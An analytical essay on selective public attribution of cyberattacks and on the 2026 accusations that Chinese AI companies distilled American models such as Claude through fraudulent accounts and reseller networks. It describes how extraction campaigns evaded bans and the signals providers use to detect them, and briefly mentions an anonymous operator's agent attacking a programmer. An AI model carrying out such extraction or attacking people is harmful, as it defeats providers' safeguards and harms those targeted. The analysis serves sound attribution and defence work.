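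An accusation can still be useful after the training run has ended. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, governments can press it to delete them or restrict their use. If it has published them, anyone may have a copy, and an accusation can't undo that. Governments could still punish the developer, ask websites to remove the model and watch for the next run. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach ten days after it began, but it had the records and didn't need consent from any government or other company.

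Governments could save some of the political time by settling these matters before they suspect anyone:

| Source of delay | What governments could agree in advance |
|---|---|
| Sharing secret evidence | Which officials may see it, and how to pass it on without exposing the source |
| Judging the evidence | One scale of likelihood, and the level that each response requires |
| Reaching a decision | A majority vote with a deadline |
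| Drafting a statement | A standard text that leaves room for the site, the rule and the confidence level |
| Preparing a response | Measures that are already lawful in every member country |

Bendiek and Schulze recommend similar changes for EU cyber sanctions, including a common likelihood scale and decisions by qualified majority. EU law already allows majority votes on some foreign policy decisions, but when Bendiek and Schulze wrote, governments had not used that option for cyberattacks. If an AI agreement merely permits fast decisions, governments might not use that option either, so it would be safer to make the vote automatic once inspectors report a suspected violation.

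Faster accusations could also mean more mistakes. When hackers attacked the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, investigators first blamed Islamic State and later concluded that it was a Russian false flag. Governments could reduce the damage from such errors by separating an emergency pause from a public accusation. Suppose that wrongly pausing an innocent project for two weeks does one-ninth as much harm as letting a forbidden one continue. A pause would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of guilt exceeded 10%. In the earlier example, a project flagged by a single source had a 27% chance of guilt, which would be enough for a pause. If severe sanctions required 90%, the 87% chance from two independent sources would not be enough to impose them.

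Inspectors could use the two weeks to examine the chips and logs while governments kept the suspicion private. The pause would need to end automatically unless the inspectors found good evidence, and the agreement would have to limit repeat requests. Otherwise a government could keep a competitor's project idle by raising one weak suspicion after another.

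## Political selectivity in naming culprits

A government that knows who attacked it may still choose not to name the attacker. As Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison announced that a "sophisticated state-based cyber actor" was targeting Australian organisations but didn't name the state. In September 2019 Reuters reported, citing five people who knew the findings, that Australia had concluded China was behind a hack of its parliament and political parties. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung counts neither Morrison's announcement nor the Reuters report as an official accusation.

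The public learns who was responsible for an attack only if somebody investigates it and somebody publishes the findings. For an official accusation, a government also has to name the culprit. At each stage, people have reasons to prefer some cases to others.

### The incentive at each filter

Investigators tend to look for attacks where someone pays them to look. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada with a satirical YouTube channel, was an unlikely customer for a security company. On 1 October 2018 Citizen Lab, a university research group, reported that an operator it linked to the Saudi government had infected his phone with Pegasus, spyware sold only to state agencies. The infection let Saudi intelligence read messages in which Abdulaziz and the journalist Jamal Khashoggi planned a social media campaign. Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi the day after the report. Citizen Lab found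 the infection only because it was already studying how governments abused Pegasus.

A security company that investigates an attack can publish its findings, sell them to subscribers or keep them to itself. Published reports are free, so they mainly serve as advertising. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at Kaspersky, called the intended result a "PR-coup". A researcher at another company said a case needed "something unique", such as a new technique, to get into a public report. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* points out that accusing a government also brings good publicity. But an accusation can provoke retaliation, and only about half of commercial reports link an operation to a particular state.

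Governments have more to lose by naming a culprit. Once they accuse another state, people expect them to follow up with charges, sanctions or a cyber operation of their own, which may discourage them from speaking at all. They may prefer to respond covertly, according to ORF America, a think tank. A false accusation would also damage their credibility. These reasons apply whoever the culprit is, but a government has another reason to stay silent about a friendly state that supplies it with intelligence or weapons.

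The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* treats selective attribution as a legitimate part of strategy. It advises governments to decide which intrusions to attribute publicly and which to "remain silent on", but warns that the public gets a skewed picture of cyber conflict if the same states keep accusing and being accused.

### Whom commercial reports leave out

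Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, looked for bias in what security companies publish. They collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by companies and 71 by independent research centres, and recorded the victims and suspected culprits in each. They expected the companies to neglect civil society groups, such as activists, journalists and charities, because these groups rarely buy expensive security services.

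Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Eight covered the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although the number of countries where Citizen Lab detected spyware servers rose from 12 in 2012 to 51 in 2018.

The 13% alone doesn't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The reports on APT28, a group that belongs to Russia's GRU, are better evidence of it. The security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns were in civil society, and Citizen Lab put the share in another campaign at 21%. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society at all, and only two gave it priority. Shares of targets and shares of reports aren't directly comparable, but anyone who knew APT28 only from these reports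 would think it rarely targeted journalists or activists.

The two kinds of researchers also blamed different governments for attacks on civil society:

| | Security companies | Independent centres |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns linked to a state | 40 | 17 |
| Linked to China, Russia or Iran | 35 (88%) | 6 (35%) |
| Linked to other states | Vietnam 3, North Korea 1, Lebanon 1 | Ethiopia 3, Mexico 3, and one each for Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates |

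Neither column is a fair sample. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that independent centres favour cases involving civil society, and Deibert himself co-wrote one of Citizen Lab's best-known reports. Seventeen campaigns is also a small number. But the right-hand column shows that governments friendly to the US, such as Saudi Arabia's, ran campaigns that the companies' public reports left out.

Maschmeyer and his co-authors acknowledge that counting reports can't establish why companies didn't publish these campaigns. The companies may have known about them and seen no profit in publishing, or they may have had too few customers in Africa and Latin America to notice them. The remedy depends on the cause, because pressing companies to publish more won't reveal attacks they never saw.

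### Who accuses whom

Wider collections show a similar pattern. In EuRepoC's tracker, Americans make the most accusations, and most accusations are against China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Within the EU, Slovakia, a country of about five million people, accounts for the largest share because a large security company has its headquarters there.

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung counted 164 official accusations by four governments between May 2014 and May 2023. The US made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. All four are Western-aligned, so the totals don't measure how often other governments make accusations.

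Researchers can't easily correct the record, because they mostly work from the same public accusations. The Modern War Institute describes a dataset of 433 incidents that includes more American operations than earlier collections do, but its compilers could add only those that somebody had publicly attributed. Segal also points out in *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations* that nobody can tell whether state-sponsored attacks are increasing or whether companies and governments are just identifying more of them.

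In *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, Egloff concludes that public attributions give a "skewed version" of cyber conflict, for political, commercial and legal reasons. He also notes that New Zealand condemned Russia for NotPetya without making its own assessment.

Some evidence counts against the most cynical explanation. *Strategic Publicity?* (Lee, 2021) examined when the US government makes its accusations. It found no systematic effect on timing from US relations with the accused state, American domestic politics or earlier accusations by companies. In two cases that Lee studied closely, one Iranian and one Russian, the timing depended partly on how the agencies involved were organised. Some apparent favouritism may therefore result from bureaucracy. But because the study covers the timing of accusations that were made, it can't rule out political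 reasons for withholding others.

### A misleading record of accurate accusations

Selective silence is different from false accusation. Suppose that rivals carry out 100 attacks on a country and its friends carry out another 100. Each filter lets through more of the rivals' attacks:

| Stage | Rivals' attacks | Friends' attacks | Rivals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 100 | 100 | 50% |
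| Investigated | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Culprit identified | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| Culprit named by the government | 18 | 2 | 90% |

All 20 public accusations are correct, but 18 of them name rivals, so anyone who relied on them would conclude that rivals were behind 90% of attacks. The rivals could fairly complain about the record as a whole, even though they are guilty in all 18 cases.

Selective silence can still cause false accusations later. Suppose investigators of a new attack find evidence that is three times as likely if a friend did it as if a rival did. Since rivals and friends in fact attack equally often, the chance that a rival is guilty is only 25%. But if the investigators take their base rate from the public record, they start with odds of nine to one that a rival did it. The evidence reduces these odds to nine to three, and the investigators wrongly put the chance that a rival is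 guilty at 75%.

*Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 12 questions for a government trying to identify its attacker. Several could reinforce this error, including which states seem likely to violate the victim's sovereignty, judging by their public statements, and whether earlier incidents point to a particular state. These are sensible questions, since states do behave consistently. But a friendly government that spies quietly will seem an unlikely culprit on both, especially if nobody has ever accused it.

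### What the accused states say

The Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies jointly published *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a volume by American and Chinese specialists. Chen Dongxiao, the Shanghai institute's president, writes in a foreword that the two countries' different views of public attribution are increasingly harming their relations. The legal scholar Fan Yang titled one chapter "The Problem With Ill-Substantiated Public Cyber Attribution".

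An American contributor, the US Navy officer Scott Collard, makes part of the same case. He observes that US accusations vary in timing, wording, channel and punishment. He thinks this inconsistency makes them look politically motivated or unfounded to the accused state, though he doesn't claim they are false. Lee's findings suggest that much of the inconsistency may come from agencies working separately, but officials in Beijing can hardly tell that from outside.

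China used to raise its own accusations privately, at diplomatic summits, often in reply to Western complaints about Chinese spying. It began making them publicly in 2020, and in 2022 it accused the NSA of breaking into a Chinese university that does military research. In June 2023 Russia's FSB accused the NSA of compromising thousands of Apple phones to spy on Russian diplomats. Neither claim is implausible, because collecting foreign intelligence is the NSA's job. Outsiders should judge them as they would American accusations, by whether anyone outside the accusing government can check the evidence.

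After Britain, the EU and NATO criticised Russia's cyber activities on 13 July 2026, its foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said they had offered no concrete evidence and called the statements a coordinated "information attack", according to News.ru. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said the West had been making baseless accusations for years. Zakharova was right that the British announcement contained no concrete evidence, but CERT Polska had published a detailed analysis of the Polish attack months earlier. The public still lacked the governments' own evidence that Centre 16 was responsible.

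Russian organisations are victims too. A Kaspersky researcher quoted by News.ru said that attacks on Russian companies rose by 68% year on year in the first quarter of 2026. A record that consists largely of Western accusations probably misses many of the culprits behind such attacks.

Accusers reply that publishing evidence would expose their sources and methods. CSIS thinks they could share more, and points to US indictments that contain detailed evidence and sometimes photographs of the accused officers. In the 1990s, Western governments also showed China satellite images and other intelligence while trying to persuade it to stop selling missiles.

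The need for secrecy explains why an accuser publishes little evidence against a rival, but not why it would name only rivals. A better defence is that an ally may stop spying after a private warning, whereas a rival may deny everything and continue. Collard suggests giving rivals a private channel as well. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet officials notified each other of dangerous activities, handled disputes through naval attachés and met annually. Such a channel might make the treatment of allies and rivals more equal, but the public would know less.

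### Rivals and friends in AI

Accusers in AI may compete directly with the companies they accuse. A company that sells access to a closed model has records of suspicious customers, so it may hold the best evidence of distillation. It also stands to gain if customers or regulators turn against a competitor. Cybersecurity companies profit from accusations too, but they rarely compete with the hackers they accuse. An AI company's evidence still deserves attention, since often nobody else will have any, but somebody without a stake in the result should check it.

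Most developers of the largest models are in the US or China, so an American accusation against a Chinese developer easily becomes part of a wider dispute between the two governments. Few other countries have enough evidence of their own to judge whether the accusation is true.

Anthropic and the White House publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation in 2026. Punto Informatico's *La Casa Bianca accusa Moonshot di aver copiato Claude Fable* reports Elon Musk's testimony that his company SpaceXAI had distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and that the practice was common in the industry. If this second-hand account is accurate, an American company has admitted to the same practice. The article describes no similar White House accusation against SpaceXAI.

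Musk's testimony doesn't clear the Chinese companies. If distillation is common, an accusation against any particular developer is more likely to be true, but more developers are probably doing it without being accused. The cases may differ in ways that justify different treatment. For example, the White House also accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using chips that the US bans from export to China. A government that relies on such a difference should say so, because otherwise it seems to object to the developer's nationality rather than to distillation.

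Governments that ignore their allies' violations would do more damage under an agreement to limit dangerous AI training than in cyber attribution. Overlooking an ally's spying mainly distorts the record, while overlooking its forbidden training run lets a dangerous model get built. The same applies to a government's own companies, which it can inspect most easily but may least want to expose, particularly if its army is a customer. Other countries that discovered the omission would have good reason to stop obeying the limit.

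### Making accusations less selective

Governments could agree on fixed thresholds for naming culprits before they have a suspect. For example, they might have to announce every confirmed training run above a certain size within 30 days, whoever was responsible. In the invented example of 200 attacks, naming every identified culprit would produce 36 accusations against rivals and 16 against friends. The rivals' share would fall from 90% to 69%. It would still exceed the true 50% because investigators had looked at more of the rivals' attacks. Officials could also evade the rule by leaving their suspicions about a friend unconfirmed. A threshold works better if it depends on something officials don't control, such as an alarm from a meter that inspectors installed.

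Eichensehr's proposed duty to publish evidence might improve the accusations without affecting the silences. It could even encourage silence by making accusations more demanding.

A government that accuses a friend gives outsiders some reason to believe it is applying a rule, because the accusation harms its own interests. But a single case could be a token gesture. Outsiders would learn more by comparing how often it accused friends and rivals when the evidence was equally strong, but they can't do that without knowing about the cases it dropped.

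Publishing non-findings would help readers judge whether a developer names culprits selectively. Suppose an American developer investigates 30 Chinese companies and 10 American ones for distillation, and catches six of the Chinese companies and two of the American ones. If it announces only the culprits, readers see that three-quarters are Chinese. If it also publishes how many companies it investigated in each country, they can see that the rate was 20% in both groups. These figures would also show if a developer had investigated no American companies at all. Totals by country would usually be enough, and naming every company that passed might reveal to a guilty one that it had escaped detection.

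Joint technical panels could check the evidence, but CSIS found that organisations that had considered acting as neutral investigators were reluctant to say they would name China or the US if the evidence pointed to either. They were readier to accuse criminals or weak states such as North Korea. An independent body that behaved this way would only add another layer of political selection. CSIS also found that governments regard attribution as a sovereign decision and refuse to hand it over.

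An AI agreement could avoid part of this difficulty by giving the panel a narrower job. CSIS argues that international nuclear inspectors get their authority from a treaty, and that no comparable treaty exists for cyberattacks. Governments that signed an AI treaty could let American, Chinese and other experts jointly establish where a run took place, how large it was and what the meters recorded. The panel would publish its findings automatically, including any disagreements, and each government would decide for itself whom to blame. Levite and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, producing recommendations that both the American and the Chinese participants found broadly acceptable, although the two sides did not negotiate every word.

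None of this helps victims whose cases nobody investigates. Egloff wants universities to collaborate across disciplines and borders so that they can challenge official accounts, and he wants democracies to support civilian research on cyber conflict. Citizen Lab found the spyware on Abdulaziz's phone without being paid to protect him. In AI, a similar group could test models from every country for signs of distillation and investigate complaints from people like Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom an anonymous operator's agent attacked. The group would still need logs from developers, who might share only the ones that incriminated their rivals.

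## The distillation accusations against Chinese AI companies

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of training their models on answers from American ones. Anthropic worked much as hacking investigators do, grouping accounts that shared traces and linking the groups to organisations. Three US agencies later published a joint warning. Like the victim of a break-in, a company that complains of distillation has to show what happened on its own computers and who was responsible, but it must also show what the culprit did with the answers on the culprit's computers.

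Both Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself. AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and some also train models on the output of competitors' models. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune (2026). The accusers object largely to how the Chinese companies got access to the models they distilled. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

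### What Anthropic found in its logs

The first detailed accusation was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. Anthropic said three Chinese companies had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a 10 June letter in which Anthropic told two senators about a fourth, larger campaign.

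| Company | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic connected them with the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure and timings that fitted its public product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Not reported |

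Request metadata is information that accompanies a prompt, such as the sender's address or software. It was useful because the accounts themselves revealed little about who was using them. Developers in China buy access from resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

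The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days and used almost 25,000 accounts, so each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which a programmer could easily send. Anthropic's case therefore depends on whether it grouped the accounts correctly. It connected DeepSeek's accounts by identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, much as a security company builds an activity cluster. Both methods can group unrelated users together. If analysts assign a reseller's whole network to one laboratory, they also count requests from the reseller's other customers, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated those requests.

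The prompts are better evidence of what the users wanted. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces text suitable for training a model to reason. They also asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning. An ordinary customer might send any one of these requests, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts would be much harder to explain. However, companies that test models also send prompts in bulk.

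Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Few investigators see an AI project this early. Anthropic did because the project relied on outputs from Anthropic's models. A developer that trained only on its own data would not have left this evidence on Anthropic's servers.

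Anthropic attributed the three February campaigns with "high confidence", in some cases because other companies had seen the same actors on their services. It said it was publishing the post to make the evidence available, but the post contains no internet addresses, account records or examples of the metadata, and its only prompt approximates the real ones. Mandiant gave outsiders far more to check when it accused Unit 61398.

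Anthropic also had something to gain. In its June letter, it called for penalties against distillers and repeated its support for controls on chip exports while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba had no comment. The February claims about access are still credible, because Anthropic was describing traffic on its own service and traced some of it to particular people. Outsiders have less reason to be confident in the accusation against Alibaba, because published accounts of the letter don't explain how Anthropic identified the company.

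### What happened to the answers

Anthropic's logs end when Claude sends its answer, so they can't show whether the company stored the answer, trained a model on it or kept that model for release. Some of the traffic may have had purposes other than training. US agencies later reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That would break Anthropic's rules too, but a company can use Claude to write programs without training a model on the results.

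Distillation also covers several practices that affect a model differently. *The distillation panic*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, distinguishes using a stronger model as a general source of training data from using it to transfer a specific skill, such as mathematical reasoning. Training data can include answers, preferences between answers, or checks on whether answers are right. If DeepSeek used Claude only to grade answers from DeepSeek's own model, none of Claude's sentences would enter the training data. The new model might then learn a good deal from Claude without picking up its style or typical mistakes, and a comparison of the two models' outputs could miss the connection.

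A developer can also distil a model without an account with its provider. Foreign buyers have been purchasing records of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The provider's logs would show only the legitimate customers, so the buyer may never appear in them. Even a company that does appear in the logs may not have trained on the outputs it received.

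Providers could narrow this gap by planting marks in their answers. The US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. A provider could instead add harmless oddities, such as an unusual order of steps, using a different set for each group of suspicious accounts. It could then look for these oddities in new models. A match would be evidence that the answers had reached the model's training data. It wouldn't prove who had collected them, because the model's developer might have bought them from someone else.

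### The White House and Kimi K3

In a memo of 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill, advanced by a House committee the day before, that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* reports that the State Department then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable doesn't show that the government had evidence of its own.

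Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, according to The Information. On 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X that the US had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, Chiacu reported for Reuters. He gave no confidence level. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that he presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3.

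Researchers disagreed over whether Moonshot had enough time to distill Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a post by Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3, by his dating, came out on the 15th. But Anthropic had first launched Fable on 9 June, then disabled it worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June. Moonshot might have had 37 days from the first launch, though for more than half of that time nobody could use Fable normally.

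Xian's joke is a good answer to anyone who thinks Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable. Large training runs usually take months, so most of the work on K3 must have started before Fable appeared. But a developer can add another model's answers near the end of training, and that could fit into two weeks. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba work out at 640,000 exchanges a day. If Moonshot worked at that rate and each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, it would collect a billion tokens in under two days. Training K3 on them once, even if every weight took part, would need

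$$6\times(2.8\times10^{12})\times10^{9}\approx1.7\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A thousand H100 chips could do that in about 12 hours. Even with the extra time needed to check the data and test the result, the dates don't rule out Kratsios's claim, but they limit how much of K3's ability could have come from Fable. K3 may owe more to older versions of Claude, which Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of distilling.

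K3's results are also weak evidence that distillation isn't the only source of its skill. In his April memo, Kratsios conceded that foreign developers who distil American models don't reproduce their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A model that beats Fable at coding therefore probably has some other source of skill. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But one leaderboard covers only some of what a model can do, and early results can overstate its ability.

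Nobody outside Moonshot could inspect the model when Kratsios made his accusation. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had reported that Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July, five days after the accusation. The weights alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a distilled model contains none of the original's weights and Fable's weights are secret. Moonshot's training data would be much better evidence. Moonshot could also train a version of K3 without the disputed data and compare the two, but it has little reason to share its data or run this test for its accusers.

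Several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and objected that nobody holds a copyright on a model's output. If they are right, "stealing" may be the wrong word for what Kratsios alleged. But copyright has no bearing on whether Moonshot did it or whether doing so broke Anthropic's terms of use.

### Nvidia chips in Thailand

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips. According to Quartz (2026), he wrote that it had acquired servers with GB300s and had gained access to others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is an advanced Nvidia system, and US export controls ban its sale to Chinese companies (Fortune, 2026).

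Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had both acquired and accessed GB300 servers. If Moonshot bought them, somebody probably broke the export rules, but if it rented time on servers that a Thai company owned, it may have broken none, since Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips abroad as of May 2026. The reports of Kratsios's post don't mention any sales documents, rental contracts or serial numbers. Thai officials could help by asking data centres who their customers were.

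The word "likely" applies only to what Moonshot did with the chips. That doubt is sensible, because outsiders often can't tell what chips are computing even when they know where the chips are. The two accusations also offer competing explanations for K3's quality, since the more computing power Moonshot had, the less its use of Fable is needed to explain how good the model is. Moonshot may have used both the chips and Fable, but each accusation needs its own evidence.

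### The advisory of 8 September

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published the US government's most detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, starting no later than late 2024.

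The advisory's "Attribution" section lists the American models each company allegedly distilled and the skills it wanted. StepFun, for instance, allegedly used at least nine versions of Claude and GPT to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. The agencies state the companies' guilt as fact, without a confidence level, and the section doesn't explain how they connected any account with any company.

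They provide more detail on methods. The companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where requests come from, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the signs that providers should look for:

- use around the clock, with none of the pauses people take
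- new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once
- coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts
- sudden changes in identifying metadata

These signs may help a provider find distillation, but they don't show who is behind it. A European start-up that distilled Claude through pooled subscriptions could produce every one of them. So could some honest customers, such as a business that runs automated jobs all night. The agencies want providers to give suspects poorer answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an innocent customer would have no way of knowing this had happened.

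It's also unclear how much of the evidence is new. Anthropic's February post had already included two of the most specific details, DeepSeek's prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Other parts may come from other providers or from intelligence. Kratsios had said in July that Moonshot built an internal platform for switching between routes. A provider could see the switching in its logs but would have to guess at the software behind it. Readers can't tell which findings the agencies reached independently, so the advisory adds less to Anthropic's claims than readers might assume from its three official signatures.

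The agencies treat the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. This doesn't follow, because a large number of requests shows that a company wanted the answers, while their importance depends on what else went into training. The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no independent estimate. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a price of $15 per million tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost about $4,500. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other providers. The agencies may also mean the cost of the research behind the answers, but they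 don't say so.

### Dates that don't fit

The agencies' account of DeepSeek contains an apparent mistake. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3. One of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies also say R1 came out in early 2025, so DeepSeek can't have trained the original R1 on GPT-5's answers.

DeepSeek later updated both models, and the agencies may have meant one of those versions. That would remove the conflict with R1's release date, but August is still late for "mid-2025". Perhaps the agencies combined a list of every model DeepSeek had queried with the names of DeepSeek's two best-known products. The advisory is marked version 1.0, and there is no sign of a correction. SecureWorld repeated the claim about GPT-5 without commenting on the date.

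The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, which could have distilled the older models on the list in time for R1. It matters because it concerns whether DeepSeek trained on the models' answers, which account logs can't prove. If the agencies had training records from DeepSeek, they should have noticed that R1 was older than GPT-5. The list for Moonshot also looks careless. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run without an account. It also counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana" separately, although the second is Google's nickname for the first.

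The advisory's statement that Moonshot used "significant" Fable data to train K3 has the same weakness. The agencies made the statement seven weeks after Kratsios's post and may have learned more since, but they give no amount or source.

### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies' only statement about the government's role is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they were using the US intelligence scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. They don't say how confident they are in that judgment.

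Some readers overstated the advisory's claim about the Chinese government's awareness of distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it, which is a stronger charge than awareness. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction or coordination in the advisory, and treats the government's awareness as an inference.

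Awareness by September 2026 would also show very little. Anthropic had publicly accused three of the companies in February, and the White House had complained in April, so Chinese officials could have known about the accusations from the news. Knowledge in 2024 or 2025 would be more revealing, but the agencies don't say when the supposed awareness began. Even early knowledge would not make the companies' conduct attributable to the state under the usual legal tests.

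China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes this as the first direct government response to the K3 accusation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI has cited Elon Musk's testimony about distilling its models. That testimony gives some support to the ministry's general point that distillation is widespread. But the ministry offered no evidence for its denial, and its argument doesn't answer the charge that companies used false accounts.

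After the September advisory, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China has since threatened "countermeasures" if the US uses the allegations to hold back its AI companies, so both countries may impose penalties before anyone outside the US government has seen evidence of what went into K3.
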